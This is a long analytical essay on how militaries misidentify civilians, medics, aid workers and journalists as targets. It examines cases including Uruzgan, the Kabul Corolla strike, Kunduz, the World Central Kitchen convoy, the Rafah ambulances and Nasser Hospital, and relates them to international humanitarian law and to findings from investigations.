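Major General Timothy McHale, who led the inquiry, called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". According to The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths*, he wrote that they had "ignored or downplayed" any information that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also faulted the command posts. They failed to give the ground commander evidence and analysis showing that the vehicles were not a threat, according to CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths*. Staff at the headquarters in Kandahar could read the analysts' messages and could have telephoned the team with the missing facts.

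The team justified the attack as self-defence. American rules allow self-defence against an "imminent" threat, even if it is not immediate, and the team applied this rule to vehicles that were miles and hours away. McHale found "no urgent need to engage the vehicles". Officers had begun arranging for helicopters to stop the convoy and find out who was in it, but the attack helicopters struck first. Stopping the vehicles would have put the helicopter crews at some risk, but it would almost certainly have revealed the women and children.

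The Uruzgan inquiry explains how one mistake happened, but it can't show how much more often eager crews make such mistakes than other crews do. Investigators don't usually transcribe the conversation before a strike on a correctly identified target. Other crews may have sounded just as reckless as this one when talking about vehicles that really were full of insurgents.

### The white Corolla in Kabul

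On 29 August 2021, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, they launched a drone strike in Kabul on a car they believed was carrying explosives for the Islamic State's Afghan branch. Hathaway and Khan record that the strike killed ten civilians: the driver, who worked for an American charity, and members of his family, seven of them children.

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. General Kenneth McKenzie, who then led Central Command, later said the military had received repeated intelligence that the next attack would use a white Toyota Corolla. White Corollas are very common in Kabul. On the morning of the strike, drone operators saw one at a building that analysts had linked to the Islamic State, and they followed it for about eight hours.

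Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, spent the day on errands and office work. He gave colleagues lifts and made several stops, which fitted the theory that he was preparing an attack. In the afternoon, men loaded containers into the car, and observers took them for explosives. New York Times reporters later obtained security-camera footage from the charity's office that showed Ahmadi filling containers with water, which his colleagues said he was taking home. The operators fired after he parked in the courtyard of his house. Officials then cited a second explosion as evidence that the car had held a bomb, though the military later thought a gas tank was the more likely cause.

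Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike that autumn. He blamed errors in execution, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and found no violation of the law. The attackers had been wrong about the driver and had also failed to notice at least one child near the target. Video showed a child there about two minutes before the launch, although according to Said, someone watching live could easily have missed it.

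Each cue had some value at the start. After such a specific warning, a white Corolla at a suspicious building was worth following. But a charity worker also makes stops and carries passengers and heavy containers, so eight hours of this should barely have changed anyone's estimate of whether he was a threat. In Uruzgan the analysts had seen the children, but the crew played down their reports. In Kabul most of the evidence that would have cleared Ahmadi was not on the video. The operators would have had to find out who used the buildings he visited, and they believed they had very little time.

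### What longer observation can do

Watching for hours did not prevent either mistake. In a mostly classified 2013 study, Lewis compared attacks by drones and manned aircraft in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. He found that an attack by a drone was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as one by a manned aircraft. When attacks harmed civilians, the average number harmed was about the same for both.

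*Playing a blinder* reports Lewis as saying that the finding doesn't mean drones harmed more civilians in total, because manned aircraft attacked far more often. An earlier post on the same blog, *drones and civilian casualties in afghanistan* (2013), says drones released 5 or 6% of all weapons fired or dropped from the air. If drones carried out the same share of air attacks, they would have accounted for somewhat more than a third of those that harmed civilians.

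The comparison can't establish that long observation makes crews worse at telling civilians from fighters. Commanders did not assign targets to drones and jets at random, and they may have used drones more often against small groups of people without uniforms, who are the hardest to identify. Many manned aircraft also attacked targets that a drone had been following. Helicopters carried out the Uruzgan strike, so a comparison like this would presumably have counted it as a manned attack, although it happened before the period Lewis studied.

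Lewis also reconstructed the drone attacks that had harmed civilians and looked for common causes. CNA's 2014 report lists poor training in patience and in distinguishing civilians from fighters, as well as long chains of communication in which someone often knew a fact that would have stopped the attack. Other casualties had little to do with status. Crews had a narrow view of the surroundings, and their small warheads did not always kill the target at once, so they fired again and sometimes hit civilians who had come to help.

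The study is strong evidence against the claim that good cameras and precise missiles are enough to prevent mistaken strikes. A crew that interprets everything as hostile is unlikely to recognise a civilian, however long it watches. CNA thinks the belief that this technology was enough made forces complacent about inadequate procedures.

Surveillance can help when people use it to test their assumptions. From 2009, coalition forces in Afghanistan worked harder to record normal civilian activity before operations, so they would be less likely to mistake it for a threat. They also changed their training and tactics. Civilian casualties from coalition operations fell, and CNA found no apparent harm to the missions. This suggests that soldiers got better at recognising fighters and not just more reluctant to shoot, but it's hard to be sure because nobody counted the fighters they let go.

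### How investigators work

Investigators can repeat the mistake they are investigating. An officer who reviews a strike by watching the crew's footage, for example, has no independent check on what the crew thought it saw. Hathaway and Khan list several problems with such investigations, including over-reliance on inadequate video, faulty strike logs, unfamiliarity with the area and units that investigate themselves. At Baghuz, the ground unit that had called for the strike also assessed the casualties.

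Mahanty and his colleagues read more than 220 military investigations and found that officers had interviewed civilians in only one in five. Officers sometimes had good reasons for not doing so, such as the danger of reprisals against witnesses. Internal reports also have gaps. In a 2013 survey that Mahanty cites, only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing a civilian. After the Uruzgan strike, the special operations headquarters at first refused to report that civilians had probably died, although drone video showed women and children at the scene, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*.

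Fear of punishment probably discourages candour. Officers received letters of reprimand over the Uruzgan strike, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reports that such a letter usually ends a career. But an army that punished nobody would give careless crews little reason to change. Hathaway and Khan point out that several international courts have treated recklessness as enough for criminal intent, so a strike described as a mistake could still be a war crime. Hathaway, who wrote their article's proposals alone, expects more from requiring states to correct faulty systems than from prosecuting individuals.

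McNerney and colleagues found that the military was poor at this kind of correction. Investigations varied widely in detail, and officers usually treated each incident as a separate event. Even the people involved often never saw the results. Lewis describes the same pattern in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2009, when commanders investigated an incident, changed their guidance and promised to do better, and then another incident occurred. In his view, this pattern changed only after an independent team studied several years of incidents together.

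The RAND researchers proposed a standard report for every case of civilian harm. It would be quicker than a full investigation but detailed enough to compare with other reports, making recurring errors easier to find. But to learn how often a cue is misleading, the military would also need to record the same details when a strike kills a fighter and when a crew watches someone for hours and decides not to strike.

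## Emblems, shared locations and attacks on medics and aid workers

The girls cutting grass in Kunar had no way to tell the soldiers on the mountain who they were. Medics and aid workers try to identify themselves in advance by painting symbols on their roofs, sending armies their coordinates and waiting for permission before they drive. Armies still kill many of them. Zhang (2026) writes in *Israeli Commander Says He’s “Not Sorry” For Ordering WCK Strike That Killed* that Israel had killed 560 aid workers in Gaza by April 2026, linking to UN News for the figure. The total doesn't show how many of these workers the soldiers had mistaken for fighters.

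### Who counts as a medic

The First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects military medics, meaning members of the armed forces who do only medical work, such as finding, carrying and treating the wounded, or running the units that do so. Additional Protocol I extends similar protection to civilians whom a party to the conflict assigns exclusively to medical purposes. These civilians can be doctors, ambulance drivers or hospital administrators, and they can work for a recognised aid society such as a national Red Crescent. The assignment may be temporary, as long as the person does no other work while it lasts.

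A rifleman who bandages a friend is still a combatant, because he still has his other duties. A shopkeeper who treats her neighbours is still a civilian, but she is not legally a medic, because no authority has assigned her to the work. Someone who does only medical work for an armed group has no continuous combat function, so he keeps his protection.

An identity card can prove a medic's assignment after capture, but a soldier can't read it from a distance. Carrying a gun doesn't rule out being a medic, because medics may carry light personal weapons to defend themselves and their patients, for example against looters. They may not use these weapons to keep enemy troops from taking a hospital.

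Medics lose their protection if they commit "acts harmful to the enemy" outside their medical duties. The treaties do not define the phrase, but the ICRC's examples include sheltering able-bodied fighters, storing ammunition and using a hospital as an observation post. The phrase covers more than direct participation in hostilities. Treating wounded fighters is not a harmful act, and neither is keeping the rifles staff take from them. A drone crew might see armed men entering a hospital whether it is sheltering able-bodied fighters or treating wounded ones.

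Before attacking a hospital that the enemy is misusing, soldiers must normally give a warning and, where appropriate, a reasonable time to comply. The warning gives the staff a chance to stop the misuse, or to correct the soldiers if they are mistaken about it. Soldiers who come under heavy fire from the hospital's windows may shoot back without waiting.

Most aid workers are legally ordinary civilians. The parties to a conflict must respect and protect people who deliver relief, and deliberately attacking them is a war crime. But a driver taking flour to a warehouse has no medical assignment and no right to display the red cross. The driver loses protection only by taking a direct part in hostilities, and the special rule about warnings does not apply.

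### An emblem is only evidence

The distinctive emblem (the red cross, red crescent or red crystal) shows medical status but does not create it. A medic who takes off the armband to avoid snipers keeps that status, and a fighter does not gain it by putting one on. A soldier who knows that an unmarked building is a hospital has to treat it as one.

The emblem is useful evidence only while few people misuse it. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use the roads around a town. Fighters drive 100 of them, and another 20 are ambulances, all marked with a red crescent. If fighters mark one of their own vehicles, about 5% of the marked vehicles are theirs, compared with 10% of the unmarked ones. Because there are so few real ambulances, marking just three of the fighters' vehicles raises the share among marked vehicles to 13%, which makes the red crescent a reason for suspicion.

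With 20 fakes, half the marked vehicles would belong to fighters. Even then, judging by the mark alone, the chance that a given vehicle was theirs would be far below a 90% threshold for attacking, so the doubt rule would still protect it. But a soldier who has heard about one fake ambulance seldom knows how many others there are, and he may overestimate the number.

Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. It is perfidy to lead an enemy to believe that the law protects you, intending to betray that belief. For example, a man commits perfidy if he uses an ambulance's red crescent to get close to a patrol and then fires from the ambulance. A separate rule bans improper use of the emblem even without an attack, such as using a marked ambulance to carry ammunition.

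These bans address an incentive problem. A fighter who uses a fake ambulance gets all the benefit but puts every medic in the area at greater risk, including those on his own side. The bans give his commanders a reason to punish him, but they do not let the enemy treat all other ambulances as fakes.

Charity logos raise the same problem but have less legal protection. In August 2025 the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) struck men around a vehicle marked with the logo of World Central Kitchen, an American charity that provides food in wars and disasters. Liebermann, in *Armed group posing as aid workers targeted in Israeli strike, Israel says*, describes an IDF video of at least eight men in yellow vests, several apparently armed. According to JNS's *Israel kills five armed terrorists posing as part of World Central Kitchen* (2025), Israel said the charity had confirmed that the vehicle was not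 its own. If so, the men were misusing the logo, but this would be perfidy only if they did it to kill, injure or capture someone.

### Telling an army where people are

Marks can be hard to see at night or from above. An annex to Additional Protocol I therefore allows medical units to light the emblem, and suggests painting its red parts over black primer so that infrared instruments can pick them out. Organisations can also tell an army directly where their sites are and, when their staff travel, which vehicles, route and times they will use. Many armies keep a no-strike list, a database of hospitals, schools and other places that their forces should not attack. Like an emblem, a notification is only evidence of protected status, so a clinic does not lose its protection because nobody has registered it.

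The information has to reach the person who decides whether to shoot, and it has to be current. The IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents Examined by the General Staff Fact-Finding*, published on 19 August 2026, describes two cases in which this did not happen, both involving the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders).

In November 2023 an MSF convoy of five vehicles left Gaza City on a route it had coordinated with the IDF. Final approval came shortly before departure, and the soldiers at the checkpoint didn't know about it. They told the convoy to wait. After some time its members turned back because they feared being caught on the road after dark, although the soldiers had warned them that turning back could be dangerous. The convoy then looked suspicious to other troops because it was coming the wrong way along a one-way evacuation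 route, and they fired.

The IDF says that its troops fired only warning shots and that ricochets or fragments may have caused the two deaths. MSF's *Gaza* (2026) describes "multiple attacks" on the convoy and condemns the decision not to open a criminal investigation.

In February 2024 Israeli troops fired a shell into an MSF shelter in Khan Yunis, killing two people. The organisation's name and emblem were on the front of the building, but the soldiers were behind it and lacked the latest information about who used it. They thought the enemy could watch and attack their route from one of the windows. The IDF notes that the lights were off and that nobody had seen any movement, but people sheltering from a battle might well keep their lights off. The missing information also matters less than it seems, because a building that normally houses civilians should get the benefit of the doubt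 whether or not a charity is using it.

The ICRC is working on a digital emblem that would mark hospital computers and networks as a red cross marks a roof. It would have to be easy to install and hard to forge, and attackers would have to be able to check for it without revealing themselves. In 2024 an international conference of states and Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations encouraged the ICRC to continue its consultations. By 2025 a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, had begun developing a common format, but the emblem still had no finished standard and no place in a treaty. Hackers who respect the law could use it to avoid a hospital's patient records, but it is not designed to help a gunner identify a hospital building at night.

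### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on MSF's trauma centre in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan. MSF staff had done what no-strike lists require of a hospital by giving its correct coordinates to several US officials beforehand, and the military had entered them properly in its no-strike database. US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* explains that the aircrew did not have ready access to that database during the strike. The crew also could not readily see a red cross or red crescent on the building in the dark.

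The crew was looking for a Taliban-held building about 400 metres from the hospital. The hospital generally matched the crew's description of that building, so the crew needed a location to tell the two apart. General Joseph Votel said the aircraft had come under missile fire earlier in the mission and was then searching for Taliban attackers on the ground (The Intercept, 2016).

The gunship opened fire at about 2:08 in the morning. By about 2:19 MSF staff were telling US officials that the hospital was under attack. The officials did not know at first who was firing, and the message passed through several levels of command. The crew stopped at about 2:38, nineteen minutes after the first calls. CENTCOM found that several American personnel did not take adequate steps in that time. The military had recorded the hospital's status before the attack, and its officials heard about it by phone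 during the attack, but the people firing did not learn of it until half an hour had passed.

Accounts differ on the death toll and on whether the Taliban had overrun the hospital. The American investigation counted at least 30 dead, while MSF (2016) puts the figure at 42, including 14 of its staff. CENTCOM says it relied mainly on MSF for its estimates and had not verified the later number. Afghan officials claimed that the Taliban had overrun the hospital, but Dawn (2016) reports that no evidence of this had surfaced, and the American investigation found that nobody had been shooting from it. Treating wounded Taliban fighters would not have made the hospital a lawful target. Even if able-bodied fighters had been inside, the attackers would normally have had to give a warning, and a crew can't do that if it doesn't know it is firing at a hospital.

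The commander of US forces in Afghanistan concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime. CENTCOM says that term is typically reserved for intentional acts. Sixteen service members faced possible administrative or disciplinary action. Hathaway and Khan note that commentators widely criticised the finding that there was no war crime. Their point about recklessness applies here, since a crew can choose to fire without checking what the building is.

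### The World Central Kitchen convoy

Israeli drones killed seven people working for World Central Kitchen on the night of 1 April 2024. The fullest public account is the Australian Government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel’s Response* (2024), by Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin. He interviewed Israeli officers and the charity, and watched 90 minutes of unedited drone footage without sound.

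The charity had sent Israel's liaison office for Gaza a plan listing the vehicles, the route and the staff, with photographs. The liaison office passed approved plans to Southern Command, the regional military headquarters. According to the Israeli inquiry, the details did not get from there to the brigade or the drone operator. Binskin leaves open whether some officers received the plan but did not read all of it. The vehicles had the charity's logos on their roofs, but the operators could not see the logos in the dark.

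The operators did see a gunman. As the aid trucks drove towards a warehouse, a locally hired guard on top of one of them fired into the air. The charity's policy was that guards should be unarmed, and nobody had told the IDF that any would be armed. The brigade's fire support commander took the shot as a sign that Hamas was hijacking the convoy.

The brigade sensibly asked the liaison office about the armed men, but nobody in the office could speak directly to the convoy. The office eventually contacted the charity's American headquarters, which exchanged text messages with a worker at the warehouse. The worker replied that the guards had "fake guns". The exchange seems to have continued after the drones hit the vehicles.

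At the warehouse the operator saw two to four gunmen among 15 to 20 people near the escort vehicles. The brigade asked to attack, and higher command refused because the aid trucks were too close. The group then split up, and the guards drove north. A drone followed them for about three minutes until up to four gunmen got out and went into another building. The brigade did not attack them. The charity's three vehicles drove west and then south. An operator had mistakenly thought one of the drivers was putting a gun into his vehicle.

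Drones hit the three vehicles within about four minutes. Survivors of the first strike moved to the second vehicle, and survivors of the second moved to the third. The brigade killed the aid workers after letting go the gunmen who had been guarding their aid.

A man with a rifle on an aid truck could be a hijacker or an escort. The Israeli liaison office called armed guards on coordinated convoys unusual, so the brigade had good reason to investigate. Its officers then extended their suspicion from one man on a truck to everyone in three other vehicles. That resembles the "guilt by association" in Uruzgan, though here the three vehicles were travelling in a different direction from the suspects.

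Even so, several safeguards should have stopped the attack. A strike in that zone needed the division commander's approval, and he had directed that there be no more strikes around aid convoys that night. Brigade staff decided that the vehicles could be attacked once they had left the warehouse. After the first strike, they did not identify the people in the second and third vehicles again, and the Israeli inquiry found that this violated the rules of engagement. Binskin attributes six of the seven deaths to that violation.

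In its August 2026 decision, the IDF lists the vehicles' departure from their agreed route among the reasons officers thought Hamas was inside. Binskin had concluded that the turn south played no part, because the brigade had decided to attack before the vehicles turned. His account is more convincing on this point, since it draws on what the head of the Israeli inquiry told him within weeks of the attack. The IDF also refers to "serious failures" but does not repeat the finding that the later strikes broke the rules of engagement. It finds no reasonable suspicion of a crime.

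World Central Kitchen rejects the decision. It says the IDF knew its team's movements and identities in advance and had "full visual clarity" on marked vehicles. The IDF as an institution did have the advance information, but the officers who ordered the strikes probably did not. The claim of visual clarity conflicts with Binskin's finding about the roof logos, and Binskin had seen the footage.

Binskin concluded that the brigade did not knowingly attack the charity. He also noted British media reports that the senior brigade-level officer involved had signed a letter calling for restrictions on aid to Gaza, and left the matter for Israel's military lawyers to consider. Opposition to aid might have made the officer quicker to believe Hamas was in an aid convoy, but it does not prove that he recognised aid workers and attacked them anyway.

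Zhang reports that Nochi Mendel, the colonel who gave the order, told Australian television in August 2026 that he was "not sorry". Britain, Australia and Canada called the decision not to prosecute "shameful", according to The National (2026). The Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA statement* (2026) refers to a parallel investigation by Polish prosecutors. If Israel gives them the recordings, they may be able to test the two accounts against each other.

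### The ambulances near Rafah

The attack on 23 March 2025 in Tel al-Sultan, near Rafah in southern Gaza, is harder to explain as a failure to pass on information. Israeli troops fired from an ambush at an ambulance, about an hour later at a convoy of ambulances and a fire truck, and then at a UN vehicle, killing 15 people. According to Democracy Now!, eight of the dead worked for the Palestine Red Crescent Society, six for the Palestinian Civil Defence and one for a UN agency.

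The IDF first said that the vehicles had approached "suspiciously" without headlights or emergency signals. It withdrew that account after a phone video came out. *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* (Frankel and Magdy, 2026) describes the footage as showing the crews driving slowly, with emergency lights flashing and logos visible.

In its 2026 account, the IDF says the troops thought the first vehicle belonged to Hamas. It says they later received a report of five vehicles approaching at high speed, and opened fire when the vehicles stopped nearby and people got out quickly. Paramedics looking for missing colleagues would also get out quickly. The reported speed conflicts with the footage that Frankel and Magdy describe, but the soldiers may have received the report before they could see the vehicles. After shooting at what they believed was a Hamas vehicle,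 they may have expected the next ones to bring reinforcements.

That explanation is less plausible for the later attacks. A convoy with flashing lights is much harder to mistake than a single vehicle in the dark. The troops fired at the UN vehicle about fifteen minutes after attacking the convoy. By then, anyone who looked at the vehicles already there could have seen that they were ambulances and a fire truck.

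Earshot and Forensic Architecture's *Israeli Executions of Palestinian Aid Workers and Efforts to Conceal Evidence* (2026) rejects the idea that Israeli soldiers killed the aid workers by mistake. The two research groups spent eleven months comparing audio, video and satellite images with the testimony of two survivors. They counted at least 910 shots (NDTV), of which soldiers fired at least eight at point-blank range (Common Dreams, 2026). They found no threat to the soldiers and no exchange of fire. One survivor, Asaad al-Nassasra, told Forensic Architecture (2026) that a colleague was shot dead while the two embraced on the ground.

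Recordings and images like these are good evidence of when soldiers fired and from where, but they don't directly show what the soldiers thought they were firing at. The close-range shots are the most serious evidence because even fighters are protected once they are hors de combat (out of action). If soldiers shot wounded or helpless people from a few metres away, it would not matter whether they had taken them for fighters.

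In its statement, the IDF says that six of the dead belonged to Hamas, but it does not give their roles or say that the soldiers knew of their membership when they fired. Hamas governed Gaza and had many members who were not fighters, so membership alone would not show that a paramedic had lost his protection.

Afterwards, the soldiers crushed the vehicles and covered the bodies. Earshot and Forensic Architecture treat this as an attempt to hide evidence. People also hide mistakes, so even a deliberate cover-up would be weaker evidence of what the soldiers knew when they fired than the shots themselves. The IDF removed a deputy commander from his position, and in August 2026 it opened a criminal investigation because the shooting raised a "reasonable suspicion of criminal misconduct".

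### When recognition is not enough

The crew over Kunduz would very probably have held fire if it had known the building was a hospital. The remedy for such attacks is to get existing information to the people shooting. An aircraft could show its crew the no-strike list alongside the target. Binskin recommended markers that work by day and night, direct communications between aid workers and the liaison office, and sharing aid vehicles' GPS positions with the IDF.

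These measures help less when officers recognise a mark but no longer trust it. The brigade in Gaza thought Hamas had taken over an aid convoy. A brighter logo would have shown its officers whose vehicles they were, but not who was inside. They needed an answer from the charity and a rule against attacking until they had one.

No mark protects people from soldiers who recognise them and want to kill them. Sharing locations can make things worse, because anyone willing to attack hospitals can use a list of them to find targets. Aid organisations therefore have to judge an army's intentions before deciding how much to tell it. Binskin acknowledged that his proposals would need "a high degree of trust and cooperation".

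Investigators can't always tell which kind of attack occurred. In January 2024 Israeli troops fired at a family's car in Gaza City, and the Palestine Red Crescent coordinated an ambulance's journey to five-year-old Hind Rajab, who was trapped in the car. Frankel and Magdy report that the IDF has now admitted firing towards the ambulance, killing its two paramedics. The IDF's criminal investigation concerns alleged failures in the coordination. If approval for the journey never reached the troops, this was a failure like the one in Kunduz, but if it did, they knew an ambulance was coming. The most useful evidence would be the record of who received the approval and when.

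## Attacks on journalists and disputes over their status

Unlike the paramedics who set out to reach Hind Rajab, journalists in a war zone have no specially protected role and no protective emblem. Article 79 of Additional Protocol I gives a journalist on a dangerous assignment the same protection from attack as any other civilian. Soldiers who can't tell whether a man with a camera is working for a news agency or scouting for the enemy have to rely on the ordinary rules about who counts as a civilian, including the rules for cases of doubt.

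### What a press card proves

The treaties do not define "journalist". According to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*, whether someone is a journalist depends on the work they do, not on accreditation or an employer, so freelancers, camera operators and technicians can all qualify. This seldom affects protection from attack, since someone who is not a journalist is usually a civilian anyway.

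A war correspondent is a reporter whom an army has formally authorised to accompany it. He is still a civilian, but if the enemy captures him, it must treat him as a prisoner of war. The ICRC's *Protection of Journalists and Media Professionals in Time of Armed Conflict* explains that war correspondents have this right because they are, in a sense, associated with the war effort. A reporter without authorisation has only the rights of a civilian detainee, even if he was riding in the same armoured vehicle as a war correspondent.

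A press card or a vest marked "press" is evidence of a person's job but, like a medic's armband, does not create protection. The treaties limit who may display the red cross but not who may display the word "press", and anyone can paint it on a vest. The ICRC leaves journalists to decide whether to wear a marked vest, because it can prevent a mistaken attack but can also make them easier to find.

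An article in *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, argues that Article 79 only stops armies from arbitrarily denying journalists civilian protection because of their profession. Armies may still take security measures to keep unit locations and plans secret, including barring reporters from the front, but they may not attack reporters for what they write.

### What could end a journalist's protection

Like other civilians, journalists lose protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, which requires an act designed to directly harm one side in support of the other. Ordinary filming does not meet that test. Live video is a harder case than a photograph published the next morning because a mortar crew could use it to aim, but someone who broadcasts a view of a city to the public has not designed the broadcast for that purpose.

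Sending the same pictures to the mortar crew so that it can correct its fire would be direct participation in hostilities. The ICRC gives gathering or transmitting tactical information for use in attacks as an example of such participation. An observer would see a person with a camera in either case, and would have to find out who was receiving the pictures and why to tell the two cases apart.

The first edition of the US *Law of War Manual*, in 2015, blurred this difference by saying that journalists could be "unprivileged belligerents", people who fight without a legal right to do so, and by comparing reporting on military operations with spying. News organisations objected. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to the DoD Law of War Manual* (2016) describes a substantial revision of the section after months of meetings with journalists. The revision dropped both passages. The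 manual still treats relaying information of immediate use in combat as direct participation, whoever does it, which is close to the ICRC's position.

Propaganda does not end a journalist's protection either. In ELAC's *Dill Quoted on Whether Journalists in Gaza are Legitimate Targets* (2024), the Oxford scholar Janina Dill says that reporting the news is not direct participation, "even if they did propaganda for Hamas". A journalist who incites war crimes or genocide may be committing a crime, but the remedy is a trial. Media buildings are also usually protected. *Protection des journalistes et des médias en période de conflit armé*, an article in the ICRC's journal, argues that even propaganda outlets are rarely military objectives.

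The ICRC and some Israeli officials disagree about people who work for a warring party's own media. In *The grey zone*, an investigation published by the Guardian, Davies, Ganguly and colleagues (2024) identified at least 23 people killed in Gaza who had worked for al-Aqsa, the largest Hamas-run media network. A senior IDF spokesperson told the journalists that there was "no difference" between working for al-Aqsa and belonging to Hamas's armed wing. They also cite a person familiar with legal advice to Israeli commanders, who said that journalists at Hamas-affiliated outlets were seen as in a "grey zone". The IDF (2025) took a narrower position in a formal statement, saying that it attacks only military targets and operatives and does not target "journalists as such".

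Under the ICRC's rule on propagandists, the spokesperson was wrong. Someone who shares Watkin's broader view of membership could reply that a soldier who films for a state army's press office is a lawful target. That comparison might apply to a cameraman under the command of Hamas's armed wing, but it is much less convincing for the presenter of a morning show on a television channel with hundreds of employees.

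A journalist who also commands a rocket squad has a continuous combat function, so his press job doesn't protect him even while he is reporting. If he has left the squad for good, his past role doesn't make him a lawful target.

### A telephoto lens in Baghdad

On 12 July 2007, two American Apache helicopters attacked a group of men in the New Baghdad district of Baghdad. About a dozen people died, including two Reuters employees: the photographer Namir Noor-Eldeen and his driver and assistant, Saeed Chmagh.

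The helicopters were supporting infantry who had been under sporadic attack. According to the army's investigation, quoted at length in the Washington Examiner's *Military Investigation Matches What Is Seen On Baghdad Strike Tape*, one crew saw men with rifles and a rocket-propelled grenade launcher (RPG) about a block from the infantry at 10:19 and began preparing to attack. The gunner in the other helicopter then saw someone "peering around a building" and thought the person was about to fire an RPG at a Humvee. The gunner's pilot looked at the same image, glanced outside without optics, and agreed.

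The man was holding a camera. The U.S. Army's *Investigation into Civilian Casualties Resulting from an Engagement on 12 July 2007* (2010) includes a still from the helicopter's film, captioned to identify him as a cameraman filming the Humvee. Soldiers also recovered a photograph of a Humvee from a camera's memory card. In a still from about a minute earlier, the investigator labelled "possible cameras" among the group. The pilot's agreement with the gunner was weak confirmation because he had looked at the gunner's picture before looking for himself.

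The crews had also seen real weapons. Photographs in the army's report show an RPG and an AK-47 found at the scene. The Christian Science Monitor's *Killings of Iraqi journalists* reports the official conclusion that the crews had identified armed men "with reasonable certainty" and followed their rules of engagement. The Washington Examiner, defending the crews, adds that the streets were empty, which suggested that civilians were sheltering from a battle. Empty streets do make it more likely that the men still outside were fighters, but photographers also go out to cover battles.

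Reuters journalists did not accept the official account. The military first said that the two men had died in a firefight with insurgents, according to Reuters reports reproduced by 1 Earth Media. The investigation instead describes a group that the crews thought was about to attack. In The Baron's *All lies*, Dean Yates, Reuters' former Baghdad bureau chief, says everything the military said about the killings was a lie.

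It is unclear whether recognising the camera would have saved the two men, since the crews had begun preparing to attack before anyone looked round the corner. But the supposed RPG made the situation seem like an emergency. Without it, the crews might have taken time to ask why armed men were walking around with cameramen. They would also have had to count the journalists as probable civilian deaths in any attack on the others.

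The investigating officer recommended encouraging or requiring journalists in the area to wear identifying vests, and telling troops when journalists were working nearby. A vest can be hard to see from a helicopter, so telling the crews would probably have helped more, by alerting them that a long dark tube might be a lens. American soldiers had already made a similar mistake in Baghdad in 2005, when they took a camera sticking out of an unmarked car for an RPG and killed Waleed Khaled, a Reuters sound technician. CBS News' *Pentagon* reports that the Defense Department's inspector general found the shooting justified and said that Reuters' safety practices had contributed to his death.

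### The camera on the hospital stairs

On 25 August 2025, Israeli tank shells hit an outdoor staircase at Nasser Hospital in Khan Yunis, Gaza, killing 22 people, including five journalists. Long War Journal's *IDF conducts inquiry into strikes near Gaza’s Nasser Hospital* (2025) quotes the IDF's initial finding that troops had identified a camera "positioned by Hamas" to observe them. An Israeli military official said troops had tracked suspicious behaviour there for days and checked it against intelligence. The only details he gave of this behaviour were that someone had covered the camera with a "towel", which might hide it from heat sensors, and that a person nearby had one over their head.

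Reuters' *Visual evidence upends Israel’s official story for deadly attack on Nasser hospital* (2025) identified the camera as the agency's. Its cameraman Hussam al-Masri had set it up on that staircase at least 35 times since May, and often covered it with his prayer rug to protect it from heat and dust. The rug appears in an Israeli drone image that the military official confirmed shows the target. An Israeli civilian who obtained the image dated it to the afternoon of 21 August, when al-Masri was filming from the staircase, according to Reuters' archive. The other "towel" was apparently the white headscarf of Mariam Dagga, a journalist who worked for the Associated Press and others.

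The Associated Press also found strong evidence that the camera was al-Masri's, and no evidence of a second one where he died. Both agencies had lost colleagues, but they based their findings partly on photographs and video that other people can check. Mednick (2026), in *New details but no answers a year after an Israeli strike*, also cites an anonymous Israeli soldier who knew about discussions of the military's response. He said the military could find no evidence linking the camera to Hamas. The soldier spoke through Breaking the Silence, an Israeli veterans' group critical of the army's conduct, and the Associated Press independently confirmed some of what he said.

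The troops had some reason to investigate a camera overlooking their positions, because Hamas had used cameras in its attacks. But the cloth over the camera was poor evidence of who owned it, since anyone filming for hours in the August sun might cover their equipment. Watching the camera for several days added little evidence, because a news agency and an armed group would each have reason to keep one there. Al-Masri was broadcasting live, so an officer could have compared the view from the staircase with Reuters' video. The army could also have telephoned the hospital's director, whom it regularly called about patients and supplies.

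The Associated Press had repeatedly told the army that AP journalists worked at the hospital. Reuters had shared its teams' locations early in the war but stopped giving precise coordinates after Israeli strikes killed many journalists. Its spokesperson said that Israel still knew journalists were working at the hospital.

The official told Reuters that troops who are not under attack need a very senior officer's approval to fire on a civilian target, and that these troops did not have it. According to Mednick's sources, a high-ranking officer had approved a precision weapon, but an attempt to use a drone failed. The division commander then approved another method. It remains unclear who decided to use tank shells.

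Most of the victims died about nine minutes after the first strike, when two more shells hit people who had climbed the stairs to help or to film. Al-Masri was already dead and his equipment damaged, so the suspicion about his camera can't explain the later shells. Nobody had warned the hospital, though the law would normally have required a warning even if the camera had belonged to Hamas.

The IDF said that six of the dead were militants, none of them journalists. One of the six was not on the hospital's casualty list, and two others were a health worker and a driver for the rescue service. The soldier said that none of the six was the intended target. If he is right, then even if the six did belong to Hamas, their membership could not justify the attack, because it was not why the troops fired. By August 2026, the military had still not decided whether to open a criminal investigation.

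### The evidence against Anas al-Sharif

On 10 August 2025, two weeks before the hospital attack, an Israeli drone hit a tent for journalists outside al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. It killed the Al Jazeera reporter Anas al-Sharif and five other journalists. The IDF meant to kill al-Sharif and knew he worked as a reporter. It said he also headed a Hamas cell and had "advanced rocket attacks" on Israeli civilians and troops.

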